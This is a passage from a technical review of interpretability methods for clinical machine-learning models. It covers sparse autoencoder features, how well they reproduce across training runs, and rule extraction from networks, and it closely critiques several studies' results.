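Simple rules described the thresholded coordinates better than they described the SAE features. However, the thresholded coordinates lost 80.9% of the variance, compared with 0.2% for the SAE, so even a perfect description of the coordinates would leave out most of the transformer's state. The SAE had an average of 18.3 active features, compared with about 14 for the alternatives, which helps it reconstruct the state, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap in lost variance.

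The good rule score for raw coordinates gives some support to Cammarata's side of the neuron debate. Many of this transformer's 256 coordinates apparently follow simple patterns when their values are large, even though training could have spread the clinical information evenly across all of them. But these coordinates aren't MLP neurons, and a small model of diagnosis codes may be easier to interpret than a network for scans. The coordinates might be enough for an audit that looks only for obvious artifacts, but explaining everything the transformer encodes requires a representation from which its state can be rebuilt.

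### Decoder folding

Researchers often train a simple classifier on a network's representations, and its weights then apply to numbers without names. *Decoder folding* rewrites such a classifier in terms of SAE features. If the classifier uses a rebuilt state ẑ = Ws + b and has weights q, its score is

q·(Ws + b) = qᵀWs + q·b = (Wᵀq)·s + q·b

apart from the classifier's own constant, which doesn't change. Each feature's weight is therefore the dot product of q with that feature's direction. The rewriting requires no new training, and every patient keeps the same score.

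Take the three directions from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with s = (0, 1.5, 2), b = 0 and q = (2, −1). The rebuilt state is (1.2, 3.1), so the score is 2 × 1.2 − 3.1 = −0.7. The folded weights are

Wᵀq = (2, −1, 0.6 × 2 − 0.8) = (2, −1, 0.4)

and the score is 0 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.7. In the folded form, we can see that the second feature lowered the score by 1.5 and the third raised it by 0.8.

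Folding also works if the classifier uses the average state over a patient's events, because averaging the rebuilt states gives the same result as rebuilding from the average code. It generally fails if the classifier uses the maximum, because each number in the rebuilt state may peak at a different event.

Antal and colleagues used the method to classify treatment-resistant depression. They counted 968 of 14,905 participants as resistant because their prescriptions showed at least two switches between adequate courses of different antidepressants. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.643, compared with 0.655 for one using the original states and 0.625 for one using hand-made summaries of the clinical history. The improvement over the hand-made summaries could be due to chance (95% interval −0.004 to 0.042).

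After folding, the ten features the team chose to display included anxiety, back pain, obesity and lower respiratory infections. They also included diagnoses dated from 1997 to 2005 and a pattern of recording in primary care. A psychiatrist might expect to see anxiety, but the date and recording features suggest that the classifier may partly depend on how and when doctors entered the data.

A folded weight doesn't measure how much evidence the training data contained about a feature. In the small example, the classifier learned only two weights, which determine all three folded weights. The third feature would have a weight of 0.4 even if no patient in the training data had activated it. In the depression study, 2,048 classifier weights determine 32,768 folded weights.

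Antal and colleagues reduced this problem by showing only features that were active in at least 20 training participants and whose weights kept the same sign in almost all of 200 refits. They also grouped features that tend to activate together, because a large positive weight on one can cancel a large negative weight on another.

The folded weights explain the depression classifier, which the team fitted to the rebuilt states. The original transformer forecasts diagnoses from the original states with its own output layer, so the weights don't explain those forecasts. They also can't show what would predict resistance in advance, because the classifier used each participant's complete history. The back pain that raised a patient's score may have appeared years after the antidepressant switches.

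## What sparse features lose, and whether they recur

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild most of a representation and still lose the part that predicts a patient's outcome. In the UK Biobank study, a classifier for treatment-resistant depression did almost as well with rebuilt states as with the originals. Other medical studies report larger losses, and many features change when researchers retrain the SAE.

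### Predicting death from the first 48 hours

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) examined FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a health record. Each event is a code, such as a high troponin result or a prescription for metformin, and the transformer represents it with 384 numbers. The sparse autoencoders converted these numbers into 3,072 features, of which 16 are active for each event.

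At the input layer, 45.7% of the features responded to a single code, but by layer 6 the average feature responded to about 30. One layer-6 feature combined high troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, with a high white cell count. It predicted death better than any other single feature.

To predict whether each patient would die, the team averaged the layer-6 features over the patient's events and fitted a logistic regression. They did the same with the original 384 numbers and with simple counts of the codes. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

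| Dataset | Part of the record | Sparse features | Full representation | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU (intensive care) | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU | Whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT (outpatients) | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
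| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

On the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV, the sparse features did worse than code counts, which are also easier to read, so the sparse features had no advantage there. On eICU, the sparse features came within 0.009 of the full representation, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.843–0.903 and 0.857–0.903). The INSPECT result for the first year is based on only 41 deaths.

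### Why whole records favored sparse features

The ranking reverses when the classifier uses the whole record. Events near death, such as orders for comfort care, reveal the outcome, so Sainsbury and colleagues report these scores only for transparency. The problem may be worse than they suggest, because they removed the code for death from the code counts but don't mention removing it before computing the other two sets of features.

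The sparse features beat the representation they came from, which seems to conflict with the data processing inequality. The likely cause is that values are averaged over each patient's events before classification. A leaked outcome doesn't explain the difference. Suppose one number in the representation is 0, 0, 0 and 4 over one patient's four events, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 over another's. Both average 1, so a classifier that sees only the averages can't tell the patients apart. A sparse feature that keeps values above 3 and sets the rest to zero averages 1 for the first patient and 0 for the second.

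The separate events contained this difference, but averaging their original representations removed it. The SAE processes each event before averaging, so its features can preserve a single dramatic event, such as a comfort care order among hundreds of routine codes. The inequality still holds, because the averaged features are not a function of the averaged representation.

A better readout of the original numbers can recover some of what averaging loses. On INSPECT, a readout trained to weight each event reached an AUROC of 0.868 for the first-year records. The averaged representation scored 0.800, but on a different split of the patients.

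### Length of stay

Sparse features predicted length of stay much less accurately than the full representation, with an R² of 0.133 compared with 0.673 on whole INSPECT records. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that keeping the 16 largest activations preserves distinct events but discards the small activations that encode amounts.

Their own results with more active features point to a different explanation:

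| Active features per event | AUROC for death | R² for length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.929 | 0.133 |
| 64 | 0.938 | 0.069 |
| 128 | 0.960 | −0.152 |

The SAE rebuilt the states better with more active features, explaining 84.8% of the variance with 16 and 93.9% with 32, but the predictions of length of stay got worse. This suggests that discarded activations were not the problem. The R² was negative, so guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

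Because the decoder is linear, decoder folding can rewrite any linear prediction from the averaged reconstructed state as a weighted sum of the averaged features. Some weighting of the features should therefore predict length of stay fairly well, unless most of the signal is in the few percent of variance that the SAE misses. The regression probably failed to find that weighting because it overfitted, with 3,072 weights to fit instead of 384. On MIMIC-IV and eICU, the sparse features lost less than 0.03 in R², so the large loss on INSPECT isn't a general property of sparse features.

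### Six ECG models and 450 autoencoders

*ECG-InterpBench* shows more clearly where information goes, because Duan applied several readouts to the same features. The benchmark has 450 SAEs, one for each combination of six ECG models, five depths, five sizes from 768 to 24,576 features, and three random starts. Each SAE averaged 96 active features per recording. For each of 49 ECG measurements, Duan chose the best single feature on training patients and tested it on other patients.

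The table gives the mean absolute correlation with the measurements for SAEs with 6,144 features. The figures for variance rebuilt are averages over all five SAE sizes.

| Model | Variance rebuilt | All of z | All sparse features | Best number in z | Best sparse feature | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
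| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.766 | 0.675 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.764 | 0.677 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.725 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

The SAEs reconstructed HuBERT-ECG's activations most accurately, but its best single features matched the measurements least well, while ECG-JEPA's matched them best. The same two models led on 100,000 ECGs from a Boston hospital, though that test covered only seven measurements. Increasing the number of SAE features from 768 to 24,576 slightly reduced the variance explained, from 0.968 to 0.948, and raised the share of dead features from 2% to 60%.

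As a control, Duan replaced the learned features with random directions under the same sparsity rule. The learned features beat them by 0.034 to 0.088, so training found some clinical structure. But in all six models, the best of the 768 original numbers beat the best of the 6,144 sparse features. This second comparison matters more for anyone hoping to read a QRS duration from one feature.

Sparsity explains part of this result. With 96 of 6,144 features active, the average feature is zero in about 98% of recordings, whereas a measurement such as heart rate has a value in every recording. Even a feature that copied a normally distributed measurement perfectly above its 90th percentile, and was zero below it, would have a correlation of only 0.60 with that measurement. A single sparse feature is therefore better suited to a finding that is present or absent than to a measurement that varies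 across all patients.

Combining features recovers much of the lost information. The 16 best features for each measurement reached average correlations of 0.41 to 0.54, and all the features together reached 0.54 to 0.68. Based on these averages, the full sparse code keeps 82 to 89% of the correlation available from z, slightly more than the 80 to 87% Duan states.

### Ten features for a CT or MRI slice

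Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, report that a few features can be enough to classify medical images. They trained SAEs on two networks' representations of 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The SAEs explained up to 94.1% of the variance for BiomedParse, a biomedical network, and up to 84.1% for DINOv3, a general one. Classifiers using only ten features kept 87.8% of the full representation's AUROC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3.

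These percentages are inflated because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. BiomedParse's full representation scored 0.907, so guessing would retain 55% of its AUROC. Ten features scored about 0.80, which is 73% of the full representation's improvement over chance. For DINOv3, the figure is 61%.

The average also covers only anatomical classification, such as recognizing which organs appear in a slice. The dataset excludes pathological cases, so the result can't show whether ten features would preserve a small tumor or an early bleed. Organs are large and appear in thousands of slices, so an SAE can represent them more easily than a rare lesion.

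As a control, Wesp and colleagues applied SAEs to a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its representations, but their features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a representation accurately even when that representation contains little of clinical value. The HuBERT-ECG result is a milder example of the same problem, and both are reasons to report performance on clinical tasks alongside variance explained.

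### Why features change between runs

Sainsbury and colleagues trained their SAE three times from different random starts. On INSPECT, only 21% of the layer-6 features had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in every run. At the input layer, where many features stand for single codes, 42% did. Features that combine many codes, the ones a clinician might learn from, were the least likely to recur.

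The team compares its 21% with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found for the language model Llama 3 8B, and attributes the lower figure to FlatASCEND's small size. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs for smaller models tend to share more features between runs, with 42% shared for a model with 160 million parameters. The lower figure more likely comes from a stricter count, since Sainsbury and colleagues required a match across three runs and Paulo and Belrose compared two.

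Too little training data could also contribute. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from language models with a reference SAE trained on 500 million word fragments. With 5 million fragments, one type of SAE preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. That share rose to 29% with 50 million fragments.

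Even that 29% may be too high for SAEs with different random starts. In two of the three matched pairs the paper shows, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be unlikely unless both started from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that more data guarantees matching features only under certain conditions, including that a single set of features is best. That condition can easily fail. Take three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second SAE might instead learn

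⅓(2, −1, 2), ⅓(2, 2, −1) and ⅓(−1, 2, 2)

These are also perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no features would match at a threshold of 0.7.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2, changing only the random start, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Of all the features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly lay in a region that was similar from run to run, although each SAE divided it up differently. Duan's ECG features behaved in much the same way.

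Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features also activated less often and tended to represent details such as word fragments. This is only partly reassuring for medicine, where a feature that rarely activates might represent a rare disease.

The sparsity rule affects how stable the features are. Top-k SAEs, the kind used for FlatASCEND, had the largest share of unstable features. A threshold rule cut that share from about 10% to 4% and reconstructed the states equally well. An SAE with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly retrained the result. This improved stability without reducing the variance explained,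 so it is worth trying for clinical teams that can train several SAEs.

A convincing description of a feature is not evidence that the feature will recur in another training run. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions could still score well. Paulo and Belrose likewise found good descriptions for many features that appeared in only one run.

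### Testing whether a model uses a feature

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether features affect what FlatASCEND predicts. Warfarin slows blood clotting, which raises a lab value called the INR, and the transformer's simulated patient records partly reproduce this effect. They set features for high INR values to zero and measured how much the simulated effect of warfarin changed.

Replacing a state h with the SAE's copy would introduce errors of its own. The team therefore added only the change that the edit causes:

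h′ = h + W(s′ − s)

where s is the sparse code, s′ is the edited code and W is the decoder matrix. If nothing is edited, h′ equals h. This reduced the background noise by a factor of about 86.

The results were still inconclusive. The edits should have weakened the effect of warfarin, and they did in three of four experiments. But only two of those three changes were larger than the average change from removing random features, and every result fell within the range that random features produced. The largest change, −0.140, was nearly three times the size of the original warfarin effect (0.052), so that edit did more than remove the effect.

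*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) provides much better evidence that a medical model uses a sparse feature. The researchers collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays, rephrased each one without changing its meaning, and checked whether nine vision-language models changed their answers. The rate of changed answers ranged from 3% to 37% across the models.

The team looked for a cause in MedGemma 4B, using an SAE trained on a general Gemma model. Feature 3818 was strongly active for formal questions, such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?", and barely active for casual ones, such as "Big heart?". Formal wording tended to produce a "no".

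In 158 cases where rephrasing had changed the answer, removing the feature's change from the network's internal state reversed an average of 44.8% of the shift between "yes" and "no" and restored the original answer in 23 cases. The same procedure had almost no effect in 158 cases where the answers already agreed.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then switched the feature off for 4,407 questions:

| Change | Questions with inconsistent answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
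|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 |
| Feature 3818 off | 10.8 | 76.9 |
| A similar but unrelated feature off | 15.4 | 78.1 |
| Questions rewritten to a standard form | 12.4 | 77.6 |
| Feature 3818 off and questions rewritten | 9.2 | 76.1 |

This is good evidence that MedGemma's answers depend on the feature's direction, because the team changed the original model where the feature was naturally active and included a control. It is less certain that the feature represents "formal wording". In one published example, the answer changed from "no" to "yes" when the question became more formal, the opposite of what would be expected if the feature represented formal wording.

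The practical benefit is modest. Switching the feature off made about 210 more questions consistent but produced about 57 more wrong answers. Rewriting the questions gave almost two thirds of the improvement in consistency with half the loss of accuracy, and it doesn't require an SAE. The SAE was mainly useful for identifying what was going wrong.

A model can also answer consistently without using the X-ray. MedGemma 27B changed its answers about half as often as the 4B model, but it gave the same answer without the image 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the 4B model. By contrast, switching off feature 3818 made the 4B model depend slightly more on the image.

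### Dropping information on purpose

Sometimes the aim is to lose information. A network that processes tissue slides also encodes which scanner made the image and how the lab prepared the tissue, and a classifier that relies on these details may fail on slides from other scanners or labs. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this information, using prostate cancer samples from a hospital in Hamburg.

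They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on images of the same tissue under two protocols, ScanA and ScanB. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the protocols and zeroed the features that pointed most strongly to ScanB. Finally, they trained a second classifier, on ScanA images only, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

| Features used | AUROC, two known protocols | AUROC, four unseen protocols |
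|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All sparse features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

On unseen protocols, sparse features helped only after the team removed 3,500 of them, and the gain was less than 0.01. On one of the four protocols, the result was still worse than with the original representation. Removing 256 features worked best on the known protocols, so a hospital with a new scanner couldn't tell in advance how many to remove.

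It is also doubtful that removing scanner information caused the gain. The team ranked features from most typical of ScanB to most typical of ScanA, so removing the top 3,500 leaves the 340 most typical of ScanA, and all four unseen protocols are variants of ScanA. A classifier with fewer features may also overfit less. Predicting relapse from 340 randomly chosen features would help separate these explanations, but Witte and colleagues used random removal only to study the structure of the representation. All the data came from one center, so the study doesn't show that the method works across hospitals.

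### Which losses matter for which purpose

For predicting a patient's risk, the loss in AUROC matters most, and a drop from 0.914 to 0.836 is too much to accept for the sake of readable features. A hospital can avoid it by making the prediction from the full representation and using the sparse features only to explain it. For a linear classifier with weights q, this adds one term to decoder folding:

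q·z = (Wᵀq)·s + q·b + q·(z − ẑ)

The last term is the part of the score that the features can't explain for this patient. If it is large, the clinician should not trust the explanation.

Single sparse features estimate measurements such as QRS duration poorly, whatever the features are named. A linear model on the full representation does much better, and software that measures the ECG directly is usually better still.

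Recurrence matters most in the search for new signs of disease. If a feature appears in only one training run, another team that trains its own SAE probably won't find it. Testing one fixed SAE on patients from other hospitals, as Holland and colleagues did with their CT features, can confirm that a feature predicts disease, but not that it is a natural unit rather than one of many ways to divide the same region. Researchers should repeat the training and report how often each proposed marker reappears.

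An audit for shortcuts can tolerate lower accuracy and unstable features. If a feature reveals that a model responds to placeholder dates or question wording, researchers can confirm this by changing the date or wording, even if the feature never appears again. The greater risk is missing a shortcut. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others, so an audit based on one SAE could easily overlook something that a second would reveal.

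## Turning learned patterns into rules on chart variables

A clinician can apply a rule such as "if plasma glucose is above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index is above 29.8, predict diabetes" using a patient's chart. She can also see which condition a patient fails and judge whether the rule makes medical sense. Several methods try to express what a network has learned as rules like this. Some look for rules that reproduce the network's outputs, while others start from a pattern in the representation z.

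### Mimic learning

*Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) describes interpretable mimic learning, which trains a deep network and then trains a simpler model to reproduce the network's predictions. The data came from 398 patients with acute respiratory failure in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Each record held 109 numbers from admission and the first four days on a ventilator.

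The simpler model, boosted trees, added together up to 100 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Training minimizes Σ_i (m(x_i) − p_i)², where p_i is the network's predicted probability for patient i and m(x_i) is the trees' output from the chart variables. These probabilities can be easier to learn from than the outcomes, because the record shows only whether a patient died, while the network's estimate reflects how likely death looked.

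| Model (AUROC) | Death within 60 days | Few ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained on outcomes | 0.723 | 0.763 |
| Feedforward network | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| Boosted trees copying that network | 0.757 | 0.784 |
| LSTM (a network that reads the days in order) | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Boosted trees copying the LSTM | 0.767 | 0.736 |
| Single tree copying the feedforward network | 0.668 | 0.677 |

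The trees that copied the feedforward network did slightly better than the network itself, but a difference this small is uncertain because the scores had standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.08. On the second task, trees that copied the LSTM did worse than trees trained on the outcomes. The best score for predicting death, 0.779, came from trees that copied the predictions of a logistic regression fitted to the last hidden layer of an autoencoder.

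A hundred trees with up to eight endpoints each are hard to read. A small single tree would be easier, but the team let its single trees grow until all patients at an endpoint had the same target value. The targets were probabilities that differ for almost every patient, so most endpoints probably held one patient each. A tree that large is also unreadable, and it overfits, so the poor score of 0.668 doesn't show how well a small, pruned tree would have done.

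Mimic learning also doesn't translate z. The trees are trained only on the chart variables and the network's predictions, so two networks that make the same predictions from different representations would produce the same trees. This applies even to the variant with the hidden layer, because its trees are still trained to match a final prediction.

### Agreement with the network

Che and colleagues don't report how closely the trees matched the networks. Craven and Shavlik had measured this kind of agreement in the 1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates artificial cases, uses the network to classify them and builds a tree from the results. They defined fidelity as the share of test cases that the tree and the network put in the same class.

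One dataset was the Cleveland heart disease data, with 303 patients. The network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, the extracted tree 81.8%, and an ordinary tree trained on the outcomes 71.0%. The extracted tree used about 12 splits and agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so the tree must have been wrong and the network right for 4.3% of patients, while the reverse was true for 1.6%.

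The same reasoning gives a general bound:

|accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network| ≤ 1 − agreement

Rules that are much more accurate than the network they were extracted from must disagree with it in many cases. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) concludes that agreement with the network is irrelevant when the goal is an accurate and readable predictor, but that extra accuracy is undesirable when the goal is to understand the network, because "these rules cannot tell us how the trained network actually works."

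A surrogate model can closely match a network's predictions and still be inaccurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate reproduced the network's output with an R² of 0.92. But its R² for the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The surrogate had probably copied some of the network's errors.

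The level of agreement needed depends on the use. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a strict standard that includes a correlation of at least 0.85 between the predicted probabilities, an accuracy gap of at most 3 points and a kappa of at least 0.8. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) scores agreement in predictions separately from agreement in structure. In its simulations, linear models could reproduce a forest's predictions well despite having a very different structure.

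### From a rule on z to a rule on the chart

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, start from the representation instead of the final prediction. Their method has four steps:

1. *Learn the representation.* A transformer turns each chart variable into a short vector, lets the vectors influence one another through attention, and produces a z of 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers.
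2. *Find rules in z.* A decision tree predicts the outcome from z. Each endpoint of the tree gives a latent rule, such as "if z₅ > 0.44 and z₁₁ ≤ −0.21, predict diabetes".
3. *Select the latent biomarkers.* The team keeps up to three rules per class that cover many patients and are usually right. It calls the coordinates in these rules latent biomarkers.
4. *Translate.* The team finds the five chart variables that most influence those coordinates. A two-level decision tree then uses them to predict which patients the latent rule selects, and its purest endpoint becomes the translated rule.

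"Latent biomarker" is too strong a name for a coordinate such as z₅, because the coordinate may mean something else after the team retrains the transformer, whereas a hospital can measure creatinine again next year.

To measure influence, step 4 averages two scores. One is the attention that the transformer gives to each variable. The other is a gradient score for variable x_m and coordinate z_j:

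s_mj = |∂z_j / ∂x_m| · |x_m|

The team standardized the variables first, so x_m is zero for a patient with an average value. A patient with average glucose therefore adds nothing to the glucose score, even if z_j depends strongly on glucose. The team also computed both scores on test patients, although it says it held the test set out entirely. This probably did little harm, because the scores don't use the patients' outcomes.

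In the Pima diabetes data, glucose ranked first at all four sizes of z, followed by body mass index and age. This consistency supports the ranking, but the dataset has only eight variables, so keeping five of them leaves most of the selection to the final tree.

### Results on six datasets

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues compared the translated rules with the latent rules and with rules from a decision tree trained directly on the chart variables. They used a score they call AUROC, which equals balanced accuracy for a rule that either applies or doesn't.

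| Dataset | Records | Direct rules | Latent rules | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 303 | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy | 184 | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| CDC diabetes survey | 253,680 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Diabetes readmission | 101,766 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

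The translated rules beat the direct rules on five of the six datasets. The exception was adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease of the nervous system and adrenal glands, where they scored 0.124 lower. The body of the paper reports this correctly, but the abstract names heart disease as the exception, where the translated rules scored 0.042 higher. The error seems to come from a different comparison on the heart disease data, in which the score fell from 0.985 for the latent rules to 0.717 for the translated rules.

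The adrenoleukodystrophy scores are fragile. The data have five severity classes, but the test set has about 37 patients, only about 15 of them outside the largest class. The average for direct rules also leaves out two classes for which the tree found no rule.

### Why a better score means a different rule

The translated rule predicted the outcome better than its latent rule in 67 of 80 cases. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues read this as a success for the translation. But the final tree was trained to select the same patients as the latent rule, so if it had succeeded completely, the two scores would have been equal.

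The bound on accuracy also works for balanced accuracy if we average two disagreement rates, one for patients with the outcome and one for those without it. On the CDC survey, the average score rose from 0.549 to 0.758, so the latent and translated rules must disagree on at least 21% of patients by this measure. For heart disease, the fall of 0.268 implies a disagreement of at least 27%. TREPAN's tree disagreed with its network on 6% of patients in the same heart data, though it could use far more than two conditions. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues don't report the actual agreement for any dataset, though it would have been easy to calculate.

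Coverage probably explains part of the improvement. The latent rules applied to about 5 to 15% of test patients and the translated rules to 15 to 40%. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are ill. A latent rule that selects 50 of the ill patients and no healthy ones has a balanced accuracy of only (0.10 + 1.00)/2 = 0.55. A broader rule that selects 300 ill patients and 50 healthy ones scores (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75. It scores higher because it finds more of the ill patients, despite more false alarms. The two rules classify at least 300 of the 1,000 patients differently.

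The comparison with direct rules has a similar weakness. The direct tree could grow much deeper than two levels, and the team scored each of its leaves separately. A deep tree can predict well overall even if each leaf covers few of the ill patients. A fairer baseline would be a two-level tree trained on the outcome with the same class weights.

An exhaustive search could match the translated rules on the training data without a transformer. Each rule is a pair of conditions on chart variables, and the CDC survey's 21 variables make 210 pairs, so a program could test every pair at every useful threshold. The search would include the translated rule, so the best rule it found would do at least as well on the training patients. The transformer may help find good rules, but the gains in the table don't show that its representation was necessary.

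Lotfian Delouee and colleagues describe the translated rules as independently trained trees rather than approximations of a black box. In Zhou's terms, these are rules made using a network. A hospital should judge them on accuracy, and they are weak evidence of what the transformer does.

### Scores that look too high

Some of the translated rules' scores are also hard to believe. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) estimates that the best possible model using all the predictors in the same CDC survey would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.752, but the translated rules average 0.758. Sampling error could explain the small excess. It is much less plausible that the average rule, with only two conditions, matches the best possible model using all the predictors.

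One printed rule predicts diabetes when body mass index is above 30 and the patient has high blood pressure, with a score of 0.76. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* also estimates a ceiling of at most 0.717 for a group of six variables that includes both of these. The rule's score exceeds that ceiling by at least 0.04, which is too large a difference to be due to chance with about 50,000 test respondents. Several other rules on the CDC and census data score from 0.94 to 0.98.

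The same question applies to the readmission result. The translated rules reached an AUROC of 0.753, well above the 0.62 to 0.68 that *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) says published models usually reach with structured data from this dataset.

Other papers report higher figures for both datasets, but most of these come from altered data. *EmbPred30* (2020) lists readmission models with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97, most of them trained with augmented data. *An Improved Ensemble-Based Machine Learning Model with Feature Optimization* (2025) reports 0.989 on the CDC survey after adding synthetic patients to balance the classes. If a team adds synthetic patients before splitting the data, the test set can contain near copies of training patients. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues do not describe any such rebalancing.

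One possible explanation is a scoring error. The final tree was trained to predict membership in the group that the latent rule selects. If the code also scored the translated rules against that membership instead of the outcome, high scores would be expected, because they would measure agreement with the latent rule. The paper states that it used the outcome, so only rerunning the code could settle this. Until then, the reported gains are too uncertain for clinicians to rely on.

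### A heart disease rule that points the wrong way

For the Cleveland data, the paper gives the translated rule that heart disease is present if the maximum heart rate is above 149 beats per minute and ST depression is at most 1.4. Both variables come from an exercise test. Healthy people can usually reach a higher heart rate, and ST depression is a dip in the ECG that suggests the heart muscle is short of blood. A patient who reaches 170 beats per minute with no ST depression has done well on the test, yet the rule predicts disease.

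The data are consistent with the physiology. In a sample of about 240 of these patients, those with heart disease reached an average of 140 beats per minute and had an average ST depression of 1.6, compared with 158 and 0.6 for those without it.

Reversed labels are the most likely cause. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* describes the original coding, in which 0 means no disease and 1 to 4 mean disease. A popular copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle uses 1 for patients without disease. For example, the first patient in the file, a 63-year-old man with a maximum heart rate of 150, is coded 1 in the Kaggle copy. He is coded 0 in JNTUH's *Heart Disease uci*, a notebook that keeps the original coding.

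The rule's balanced accuracy of 0.73 supports this explanation, because it means that patients who met the two conditions were more likely to carry the label that the team treated as disease. Swapping the labels would lower the score to 0.27, which is worse than guessing. The team cites the UCI repository as its source, so it may instead have used the right labels and printed the wrong class name.

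No accuracy figure could have exposed the reversed labels, because a network learns them as well as correct ones. A cardiologist cannot judge the latent rule, "if z₁₂ ≤ 0.15 and z₁ > 0.33, heart disease is present", but she could spot the fault within seconds once the rule is translated into chart variables. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) involved clinicians in inspecting a readable model because dangerous properties of a black box can go unnoticed.

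Someone still has to check that the rule relates each variable to risk in the right direction. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues point out that maximum heart rate and ST depression are recognized cardiac risk variables, but they don't mention that the rule uses both backwards.

The latent rules for heart disease need checking too. With 61 test patients, a balanced accuracy of 0.985 means about one mistake, whereas Craven and Shavlik's network misclassified about 15% of patients in the same dataset. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues suggest that a lucky split of the data may partly explain this. All four sizes of z gave scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on the same test patients, so it is also worth checking for an error in data preparation.

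### Rules that can abstain

Radiuk, Barmak and Krak (2026), in *SEMTRA*, build rules on top of a transition matrix. A ridge regression first translates a frozen network's features into named attributes. The method then selects 15 attributes that it can estimate well and that depend strongly on the network's features. It cuts each one into ranges, such as low, medium and high, at thresholds θ that minimize

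J(θ) = 0.65·H(θ) + 0.35·p(θ)

Here H measures how mixed the classes remain after the cut, and p measures how many cases lie near the threshold. The second term discourages cuts through crowded regions, where a small error would move many cases to the other side. Both terms run from 0 to 1.

The rules combine these ranges. If several rules apply and disagree, the method favors those with more support and higher confidence. If none applies exactly, it accepts the nearest rule if no more than a quarter of its conditions fail. Otherwise it abstains, which in a hospital could mean passing the case to a doctor.

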